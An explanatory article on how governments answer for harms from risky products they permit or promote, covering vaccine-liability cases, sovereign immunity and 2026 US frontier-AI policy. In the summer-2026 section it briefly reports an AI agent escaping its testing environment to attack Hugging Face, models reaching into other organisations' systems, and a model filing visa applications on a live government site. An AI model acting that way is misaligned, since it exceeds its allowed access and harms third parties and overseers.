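# Accountability of governments that permit or encourage risky AI deployment

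## What it means to hold a government accountable for a risk it allowed

Governments decide which risky products and activities may go ahead. They license medicines, certify aircraft and issue permits for driverless cars, and they often fund industries they want to grow. When one of these products injures someone, the injured person usually turns first to the company that made it, but an official may have examined and approved it beforehand. Whether and how the state must then answer for the injury is an old question in law and political theory, and it now applies to artificial intelligence too.

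One unusually clear case involves a polio vaccine. On 27 October 1963 Mary Jane Griffin, who lived in a suburb of Philadelphia, took part in a mass immunisation campaign organised by her county medical society and swallowed a dose of live-virus vaccine made by Pfizer. About a month later she fell into a coma, and when she came out of it she was permanently quadriplegic.

Her dose came from Lot 56, which a federal body, the Division of Biologic Standards, had tested and released for sale in July 1962. The Division's rule required it to inject monkeys with the vaccine virus, compare the damage with that from a reference strain, and pass a lot only if the results demonstrated that it was no more harmful to nerve tissue than the reference. Four of the thirty monkeys that received Lot 56 developed lesions. Two of the four had lesions of the most severe grade, and one of those two was also paralysed.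 None of the 305 monkeys injected with the reference strain had average lesions that severe or became paralysed. The scientist responsible for the evaluation later testified that the lot had given her pause. Officials passed it anyway, reasoning that the bad results fell within the normal "biological variation" between monkeys.

In *Griffin v. United States* (1972), the federal district court in Philadelphia found the government negligent for releasing the lot and failing to recall it, and awarded Griffin and her husband about $2.06 million. In *Richard J. Griffin and Mary Jane Griffin, His Wife v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Court of Appeals upheld the finding of liability and the calculation of damages, but ruled that the trial judge should have given effect to a release the couple had signed when Pfizer settled with them for $350,000.

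The appeal judges noted that the Griffins did not challenge the Surgeon General's decision to approve a live-virus programme or the regulation that laid down the monkey test. The couple complained only that officials had not followed the regulation. The trial judge had gone further, remarking that a regulation could properly have exposed the public to the same small risk if its drafters had thought the benefits worth it. In that case, Griffin would have suffered the same injury but would probably have had no claim against the government.

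### Four kinds of state involvement

*Permitting* means licensing, approving, certifying, clearing or exempting an activity that the state could have stopped or conditioned. A permission of this kind can be traced to a dated decision and an official who had the power to refuse. The release of Lot 56 was one example. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission gave another when it let Cruise run driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock. Until then, the public could use the service only at night (CalMatters, 2023). The city had asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements first and to expand the service in steps (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision*, 2023). On 2 October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's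 driverless permits. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) listed among the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

A state that *declines to regulate* leaves much less of a record. An agency may have power over a technology and not use it, or the legislature may never have given any agency that power. Either way, the complaint is about an omission, and the person making it must first show that somebody in government ought to have acted. The line between declining to regulate and permitting can be thin. An exemption from an existing rule is a permission, since an official had to grant it, but the absence of any rule is a failure to regulate.

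*Promotion* covers subsidy, government purchasing, official backing, and laws that give an agency the job of helping an industry grow. It tends to increase use of the technology and therefore the number of people exposed. It also gives the government a stake in the technology's success, which is awkward if it also has to judge whether the technology is safe.

A *liability shield* is a law that limits or removes a company's liability for harm. In the United States, the law of torts (civil wrongs for which a victim can claim money) is mostly state law, but Congress can override it or cap the sums courts award. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) points out that such a statute may displace state law completely or leave parts of it in force. A shield moves the loss from one party to another. If Pfizer had been shielded, the Griffins would not have received their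 settlement and could have pursued only the government and the county medical society.

A government can do more than one of these things to the same product, but none of them is the same as using it. The TruDi Navigation System, an AI-assisted device for surgeons, illustrates the difference. It is one of at least 1,357 AI-integrated medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, according to The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients*. Two patients who suffered strokes have sued in Texas, alleging that the device's AI contributed. Reuters, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, could not verify the allegations, the FDA's incident reports do not establish causes, and the maker denies a link. Suppose a patient proved such a claim. If the operation took place in a federal veterans' hospital, the surgeon might well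 be a government employee, and the government would be subject to the ordinary rule that employers answer for their staff. If it took place in a private hospital, the government's only part would be the FDA's decision to let the device onto the market. The second case raises the problem of permission, because everyone who handled the device worked for someone else.

### What accountability consists of

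*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly, so that researchers can check for it, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Politicians use the word more broadly, for almost anything they approve of in government.

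Bovens does not list a standard among the elements of accountability, but a forum needs one to judge by, and he observes that different forums apply different standards. An analysis of permits should treat the standard as a separate element, because much depends on whether any rule existed for the official to break. In Griffin's case, the actor was the Division of Biologic Standards, the forum was a federal court, the standard was the monkey-test regulation, and the consequence was a judgment for $2.06 million.

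Bovens's definition of accountability excludes some things that governments call by that name. Publishing documents is not enough on its own, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise them. Consulting the public before a decision does not qualify either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, although they need not be formal and the forum need not impose them itself. Although accountability looks back, officials who expect to answer for a decision may adjust it in advance.

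When California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, the company was the actor and the department was the forum. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's driverless passenger service. Both steps held Cruise to account, but neither required the commission to justify its own August approval to anyone who could penalise it for a bad answer.

Bovens sorts accountability mainly by forum. His list includes professional bodies and interest groups, but four kinds of forum matter most for questions about permits.

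| Kind | Typical forum | What the forum judges by | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Civil and administrative courts | Statutes, regulations, precedent | Damages, or an order against the decision |
| Political | Ministers, parliament, voters | Policy results and public confidence | Resignation, lost office, changed policy |
| Administrative | Auditors, ombudsmen, inspectors | Legality, probity, efficiency | A critical report, which parliament may act on |
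| Criminal | Penal courts | Criminal law | Conviction and punishment |

Bovens classes penal courts under legal accountability, but they are worth separating because a government that will pay damages may still be impossible to prosecute. When he wrote, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal liability, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for both central and local government. Individual officials had less protection. In France, some had to appear before criminal courts over HIV-contaminated blood products.

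A single death can start several of these processes. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her family, and prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*. Her husband and daughter also sued the city and the state for negligence, according to KTAR, a Phoenix broadcaster. In an earlier claim against the city, they alleged that it had failed to take reasonable care around the stretch of road where she died.

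Deciding whom to hold accountable inside a government is hard, because many officials work on a licence and some of them will have left by the time anyone is hurt. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation accountable, or the person at the top, or each official in proportion to what they did. American tort law mostly holds the organisation accountable. An injured person sues the United States, and since the late 1980s Congress has barred tort claims against federal employees personally for what they do in the course of their jobs. Damages come from a standing federal fund, so a judgment may have little effect on the officials who made the mistake.

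### What a negligence claim has to prove

Negligence is the usual basis for a claim like Griffin's. The claimant normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

The government denied that it owed a duty to individual consumers, arguing that the vaccine rules created obligations only to manufacturers and the public in general. The appeals court found nothing to show that Congress had meant to protect the public only as a whole. Releasing Lot 56 breached the government's duty because the lot had not passed the test as written in the regulation. That made the release negligent, with no need to consider what a reasonable scientist might have done.

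The trial judge spent much of the opinion on causation. Montgomery County had received vaccine from two batches, Lot 56 and Lot 71, and no surviving record showed which one Griffin's dose came from. Pfizer did not produce the lot records that would have settled the question. The judge inferred the answer from the presence of Lot 56 in the county, the character of that lot and the nature of her disease. The link between breach and injury must also be direct enough, which usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. That was easy to decide in this case because the monkey test existed to prevent this very harm.

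Griffin had clearly been harmed, but the amount of compensation was open to argument. The judge awarded her about $560,000 for medical costs and lost earnings and $1.2 million for pain and suffering, and awarded her husband $300,000 for the loss of her services and company.

Someone who sues a government for permitting a product has to show that an official who did the job properly would have refused, and that the refusal would have kept the product away from the victim. A suit against the manufacturer doesn't require this. The Griffins could rely on the regulation to show it, because a lot that failed could not lawfully be sold. A claimant needs a much longer argument when the regulator was free to approve or refuse.

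### Sovereign immunity and its partial waiver

Even a claimant who can prove all this may be blocked by sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. The Australian Law Reform Commission, in *Executive immunities from civil liability*, quotes a judge who traced the rule to two old ideas: a monarch's own courts could not hear a case against the monarch, and a monarch could do no wrong. A speaker told the House of Commons in July 1947 that the first idea was settled in English law by the thirteenth century (Hansard, 1947).

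Before the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, lawyers had found ways around the Crown's immunity from suit in tort. In most British cases the claimant sued an individual official and the Crown paid. This failed when nobody could identify the official, or when the official could not be sued personally for some other reason. The House of Lords had also recently raised legal objections to some of these workarounds. According to *The Crown Proceedings Act, 1947* (*Canadian Bar Review*, 1948), a remedy depended on the grace of the Crown except in suits against the Minister of Transport. The Act made the Crown liable in tort much as a private person would be, with exceptions. South Australia had limited the immunity by statute nearly a century earlier, in 1853.

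Until 1946, a person injured by a US federal employee could in practice only ask Congress for a private bill, a statute granting relief to a particular claimant. Contino and Kuersten (2023) report in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* that the Congress of 1939 and 1940 considered more than 1,700 such bills and passed over 300. The bills were a burden on Congress, and critics thought the outcome depended too much on political favour. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 moved these claims to the courts. It lets people sue the United States for the negligence of federal employees at work, wherever a private person would be liable under the law of the state concerned. Payments under the Act came to about $525 million in the 2022 fiscal year.

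The comparison with a private person fits a postal van hitting a pedestrian better than it fits vaccine licensing, which private people do not do. The judge in *Griffin* had to imagine the Division as a private corporation that Pennsylvania law had charged with releasing only lots that met the regulation. The Act also does not make the United States liable for its independent contractors, let alone for a company that merely holds a licence, so the fault has to lie in what the officials themselves did or failed to do.

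Congress waived only part of the immunity because it worried about the cost to the Treasury and feared that officials might choose whatever was least likely to bring a lawsuit instead of what was best for the public. It kept the bar on several kinds of claim, including those over official choices that involve policy judgment. The government relied on that exception against the Griffins and lost, because the regulation had left the Division no policy choice.

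### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, such as the large models behind ChatGPT and other well-known chatbots. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Cruise's cars and the TruDi device also use AI, but each does one job, and an agency that reviews them knows roughly what failure looks like. A single general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and run tasks for a business its developer has never heard of. That makes it hard to write a test as definite as a comparison with a reference strain of virus, and so hard to say afterwards that an official broke the rule by allowing the model. Governments have begun to regulate these models and to promote them, sometimes both at once.

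The Griffins won because a rule existed, officials had broken it, and a court could determine that they had. Without any one of these conditions, it is unclear what a government body owes when a private company causes harm with its permission. It might owe the victim money or an explanation, or it might owe something only to the legislature that gave it the power to grant permission.

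## How governments have permitted and promoted frontier AI

Since mid-2025 the US federal government has promoted frontier AI, declined to regulate it and begun to reduce its developers' legal exposure. There is a dispute over whether the government has also permitted frontier AI by clearing models for release. Officials deny that they license anything, but in June 2026 one leading developer withdrew its newest models after a government order, and another held back a launch because the government asked it to.

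### Promotion

The administration openly wants the industry to grow, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, combined support for AI with pressure on regulators. Under the plan, officials were to review every investigation the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, had opened under the previous administration, to make sure none relied on theories of liability that unduly burdened AI. Agencies that award AI-related funding were to consider each state's AI rules and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective.

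Governments also support frontier AI by buying it. Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed agreements that let the Pentagon use their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. A presidential directive then set deadlines for the military and intelligence agencies to buy and deploy AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

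This makes the government a customer of companies whose models it may also have to judge. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Four months later a different department restricted Anthropic's best models.

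### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an order about AI and cybersecurity. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already ran a voluntary testing programme. OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to it, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to give the government access to their models, as Claims Journal reported in *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (2026).

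The first draft of President Trump's executive order on AI asked for 90 days of access to advanced models before their release, according to *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026). It did not require federal approval of the models (*Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed, saying that he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Mitchell, 2026).

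On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

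Officials also had to work with developers to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can jointly choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, which may happen well ahead of any public launch, though press reports often described the period simply as 30 days before release.

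The tests concern cyber capabilities only. A model that was useless to hackers but gave dangerous medical advice would fall outside them.

Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A clause near the end of the order, standard in executive orders, says that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials. A person harmed by a model therefore cannot sue merely because officials failed to follow the order.

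The order also promotes the models it subjects to review. Section 2 directs officials to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, available to state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities.

### The summer of 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos and Fable. The order used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at scale, so the models went offline for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal writer Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government had enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. The Brennan Center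 reports suspicions that the quarrel with the Pentagon played a part in the order, but the administration's allies deny this. Anthropic has since resumed public releases, launching Fable 5.2 in November.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress describes these events and quotes the statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

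All of this happened before the scheme promised in the order existed. Officials finished the scheme by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor, and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller developers' objections to the secrecy. Companies outside the briefing had to decide whether to join the scheme without having seen its terms.

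Even the companies involved had limited access to the draft framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that industry had sent back edits, but that companies in the process were essentially relying on memory for the draft's contents. The scheme also had no procedure for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. This was a conspicuous gap, because one of OpenAI's agents had broken out of its testing environment over the summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covered and who had access to it among the unknowns. It is now the subject of a lawsuit.

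### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step did. It says the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. It also argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

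People other than the president's opponents have also made this charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeated its writer's earlier prediction that the order would in effect create an involuntary preapproval regime, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, by the newsletter writer hightechir, argues that developers might feel compelled to take part even without threats. The government helps choose the partners who get early access, so taking part brings a commercial advantage. The tests are classified, so a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Developers may also join to head off stricter rules later.

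Those who reject the label can point to the order itself, which explicitly rules out licensing. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) stressed that the government gets access only with the developer's permission, and Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. A developer that ignored the scheme would therefore break no rule in the order. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under a different power, and OpenAI agreed to a request. The newsletter also considers that the scheme may become irrelevant if nothing forces developers to use it.

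The two sides are partly talking about different things, since one describes the law and the other describes what companies feel able to do. The evidence about what happens in practice is thin. It comes mainly from two episodes in one month, and only OpenAI's ended in anything like an approval. The claim that OpenAI acted out of fear is an inference, because the company's statement mentions only a request and its continuing engagement with the government. The clearest test would be a developer releasing a covered model without the review.

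A formal licence is not necessary for accountability, though. By 12 June the government had shown that it could stop a frontier model. If Axios's report is right, the go-ahead of 8 July was a permission, whatever officials call it.

### Why the answer matters

Officials who clear a model for release make a decision that a court, a congressional committee or an auditor can ask them to justify. If their review is only advisory, the company alone decides whether to release the model, and officials can say that they merely looked at it.

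If GPT-5.6 had caused serious harm through a weakness that the government's testers had seen, someone would have had to decide that the weakness did not justify holding the model back. Calling the process voluntary makes that person harder to identify. It also lets the government influence releases without issuing a decision that anyone can readily challenge.

The Griffins could check the release of their vaccine lot against a published regulation, but nobody outside the process can do the same for a frontier model while the tests are classified and the framework is secret. Even a claimant who proved that officials had cleared a dangerous model would struggle to prove that they had broken a rule.

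It is also unclear which body would be accountable. The NSA's director designates the models, the Commerce Department tests them and controls their export, and White House officials coordinate. The Commerce Department's testing centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is formally independent within the department. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

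Secret clearance also creates a danger that officials could refuse permission for bad reasons. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or who delays one company's release while approving a model from a rival in which his family has invested. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

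### Declining to regulate

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order giving the attorney general 30 days to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers and states split over Trump AI preemption order*.

In September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models had reached into other organisations' systems, the White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

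- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord imposes no legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". If the companies keep their word, they will answer to their own directors and auditors, but the accord gives nobody a new way to question the officials who settled for self-policing.

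On 4 October Trump announced a task force of officials called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first real test concerned Anthropic, which disclosed that a model under evaluation had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was meant to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load.

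The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). At its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

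### Easing legal exposure

In March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to expose AI companies to "open-ended liability" that might lead to excessive litigation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bills in Congress would go further by shielding developers from some claims.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reported that members of the Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November and discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on a software company's news page, reported that the Force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The Reuters report does not mention such advice.

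On 7 December the White House issued a memo on the same theme. Agencies have 12 months to encourage companies to report cyber incidents they have no legal duty to disclose, and should propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. The memo also instructs agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities", as quoted in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). It covers industry generally, and the 12 months are a deadline for agencies, not a year of immunity for AI developers.

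An agency can promise not to bring its own enforcement case, but it usually needs a statute to stop an injured person from suing, so the memo falls short of a full liability shield. The memo could even make the government easier to hold to account, because an agency that has received a report about a dangerous model and done nothing cannot say it did not know.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Some governments openly permit AI experiments through regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under official supervision, often with relief from some of the usual rules or penalties. A sandbox leaves a better record of the permission than the American review of frontier models does, because an identifiable authority agrees to written conditions for a limited time.

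Under article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, each member state must have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. A company agrees a plan with the national authority, which supervises the testing, gives guidance and can suspend the work if it finds significant risks that nobody can adequately reduce. At the end the authority writes a report, which the two can agree to publish.

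Article 57 of the EU AI Act keeps companies in a regulatory sandbox liable under European and national law for damage that their experiments cause to other people. A company that keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act. The article does not make the supervising authority liable, so a victim who wanted to sue the authority would have to rely on national law.

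In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would postpone them until December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Such a delay is a decision not to regulate for a while, but it goes through a legislature in public, so voters can see who supported it.

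Texas created its sandbox in a 2025 statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months while the state waives certain laws, and must report on the system's performance every quarter. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish the company for breaking a waived law. The statute's own bans, such as the one on developing AI to encourage self-harm, still apply.

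Under Utah's scheme, which dates from 2024, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs agreements with individual companies. These agreements can reduce fines or give a company time to correct a violation before any penalty. In January 2026 the state announced that it was using the scheme to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions.

The SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) lists it among the measures that senators introduced in September 2025.

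Sandboxes suit products with a defined job, such as renewing prescriptions, because the authority can specify what the system may do and count its mistakes. The American review covers general-purpose models, and officials have so far not published the terms on which they let one go ahead.

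## Discretionary-function immunity in the United States

A person who sues the US government for allowing a dangerous product has to overcome the discretionary-function exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, section 2680(a) of title 28 of the United States Code. It bars any claim "based upon the exercise or performance" of "a discretionary function or duty", or on a failure to perform one. The bar applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so it holds even if the government was careless.

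The same subsection protects the government from liability when an employee takes due care in carrying out a statute or regulation, even an invalid one, and when an official makes a bad policy choice. The government can be liable when an official disobeys a rule or is careless about something unrelated to policy.

Congress did not want people to challenge policy through damages suits. The Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the leading case on regulators, quotes a 1945 House committee report that named the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission as examples of agencies whose discretionary acts would be exempt. The committee thought tort claims were the wrong way to test the validity of a law or regulation. It also expected the Act to cover ordinary torts by the staff of regulatory agencies, as it did those of other federal employees. In 1984 the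 Court described the exemption's aim as preventing judicial "second-guessing" of decisions grounded in social, economic and political policy.

Almost everything an official does involves some judgment, including driving a car. The Supreme Court defined which judgments are immune in a line of cases that began with Dalehite v. United States (1953), which arose from a fertiliser explosion aboard a ship in Texas City.

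### Texas City

On 16 April 1947 the freighter *Grandcamp*, carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser, caught fire at the docks in Texas City, Texas, and exploded. A second ship carrying the same material exploded the next day. More than 500 people died.

The fertiliser came from a federal programme in which the army used idle munitions plants after the war to supply Germany, Japan and Korea. Contractors ran the plants to the army's specifications. The family of Henry Dalehite, who died in the disaster, brought a test case for about 300 claims worth some $200 million. The trial judge found the government negligent on many counts, including bagging the fertiliser too hot, packing it in paper and failing to warn the people who would handle it.

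In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) the Supreme Court ruled for the government by four votes to three. The majority held that protected discretion covers drawing up a programme's plans and specifications as well as deciding to start it. Subordinates who follow those plans share the protection. The temperature at which the fertiliser was bagged was part of the plan, and lowering it would have cost money and slowed production. The Court concluded that officials had made all the disputed decisions at a "planning rather than operational level".

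Justice Robert Jackson dissented, pointing out that a private manufacturer also balances cost against safety and pays damages when it gets the balance wrong. In his view, the majority had merely amended the old maxim that the king can do no wrong to say that he can do "only little wrongs".

In Texas City, the government had ordered the fertiliser and specified how to make it. A regulator that had only allowed a private company's fertiliser onto the ship would have had an easier defence.

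Two years later the Court showed that the exception had limits. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Coast Guard had failed to keep a lighthouse working, and a tug had run aground. The decision to provide a lighthouse was discretionary, but failing to maintain it afterwards involved no policy judgment. The Court also rejected the government's argument that it could not be liable for functions that only governments perform, and did so again in a 1957 case about fighting a forest fire.

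### Aircraft that nobody inspected

In July 1973 a fire started in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 that the Brazilian airline Varig was flying to Paris. The pilots landed in a field, but smoke and toxic gas killed more than 120 people. The airline and the families sued the United States. They argued that federal officials had certified the plane's design even though the lavatory's waste bin did not meet safety rules requiring it to contain a fire. The Court heard the case together with one about a small aircraft that had crashed after a fire in its cabin heater.

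Manufacturers had to make sure that their aircraft met the rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spot-checked their work. In effect, the claimants were complaining that officials had certified the aircraft without inspecting the parts that failed.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the discretionary-function exception barred both suits. It reasoned that spot-checking was a policy decision about how to balance air safety against "the reality of finite agency resources". The exception also covered the inspectors who carried out the programme, because the agency had given them the job of deciding how far to trust each manufacturer.

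A safety rule on waste bins may well have been broken in the *Varig* case, but that rule bound Boeing, and no rule required a federal official to inspect the bin. Mary Jane Griffin's case was different because a federal body was itself required to apply a test that her vaccine lot had to pass.

### The two-step test

After *Varig* the government argued that the exception covered everything agencies do in their regulatory programmes. The argument reached the Supreme Court in another polio case. On 10 May 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, a two-month-old baby, swallowed a dose of Orimune, an oral vaccine made by Lederle Laboratories. Within a month he had severe polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. The Communicable Disease Center, a federal agency, concluded that the vaccine had caused the disease.

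His family settled with Lederle and sued the United States over two decisions. One was the Division of Biologic Standards' decision to license Orimune in 1963. The other was the Food and Drug Administration's release of the lot that contained his dose. The appeals court that had upheld the government's liability to Griffin in 1974 now threw out the Berkovitz claim, because it thought that vaccine licensing resembled the scheme in *Varig*. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, rejected the argument that all regulation is immune, and set out a test with two questions:

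1. Did the conduct involve an element of judgment or choice? It did not if a federal statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribed what the employee had to do, because the employee then had "no rightful option but to adhere to the directive".
2. If there was a choice, was the judgment of the kind that the exception was designed to shield? It was only if it was based on considerations of public policy.

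The government is immune only if the answer to both questions is yes. A claimant who gets past the exception must still prove negligence and causation.

The Court then went through the family's allegations one at a time, assuming for the moment that they were true.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials licensed Orimune without receiving the required test data | Could proceed | The law made the data a condition of the licence |
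| They licensed it without deciding whether it met the safety standards, or after deciding that it did not | Could proceed | They had to examine the vaccine and find that it complied |
| They decided that it met the standards, but were wrong | Left to the trial court | It depended on whether that decision involved policy |
| The agency chose a poor system for checking lots | Barred | The regulations let the agency decide how to police lots |
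| The agency had a firm policy of testing every lot and blocking failures, and officials knowingly released a bad one | Could proceed | Such a policy would have left the officials no choice |

*Berkovitz* left open whether the government can be liable for a poor scientific judgment. The family argued that deciding whether a vaccine complied with the regulations meant applying objective scientific standards, while the government argued that it took considerable policy judgment. The Court agreed that this was the right question but declined to answer it, because the regulations were "particularly abstruse" and it had little evidence of how officials applied them.

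Whether the government is immune for a mistake in the monkey test depends on what the regulation lets officials consider. Suppose they examine the lesions in the test monkeys and wrongly conclude that a vaccine is no more harmful than the reference strain. If the regulation requires only that comparison, they have made a scientific mistake, and the discretionary-function exception does not cover it. If the regulation also lets them consider factors such as whether rejecting the vaccine would leave children unprotected, the same mistake is part of a policy decision and the government is immune.

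The family based its claim about the release of the lot instead on a policy that the agency had allegedly adopted for itself, because the regulations allowed the agency to test lots and block bad ones but did not require it to. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that an employee who knew that a lot had failed would have no discretion to release it, which helped the family's case.

An agency can therefore create a mandatory directive by writing down what its staff must do. This gives agencies an incentive to avoid strict internal checklists, which future claimants could cite. An agency that tells its staff to use their judgment is much safer from lawsuits.

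### Policy that nobody has to have considered

*Berkovitz* left open how a court should decide whether a judgment was based on policy, and whether the official's thinking mattered. The Court answered both questions in a later case about a failing savings bank.

Thomas Gaubert was the chairman and largest shareholder of Independent American Savings Association, in Texas. Federal regulators had doubts about his other business dealings, and at their request he gave up his role in management and pledged $25 million in property as security for the bank. In 1986 the regulators threatened to close the bank unless its directors left. The directors resigned, and the regulators recommended replacements. Officials then got involved in the bank's daily affairs, advising on whether subsidiaries should file for bankruptcy, recommending a consultant and mediating salary disputes. The new management soon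 announced that the bank was insolvent. Gaubert sued for $100 million to recover the value of his shares and the property he had pledged.

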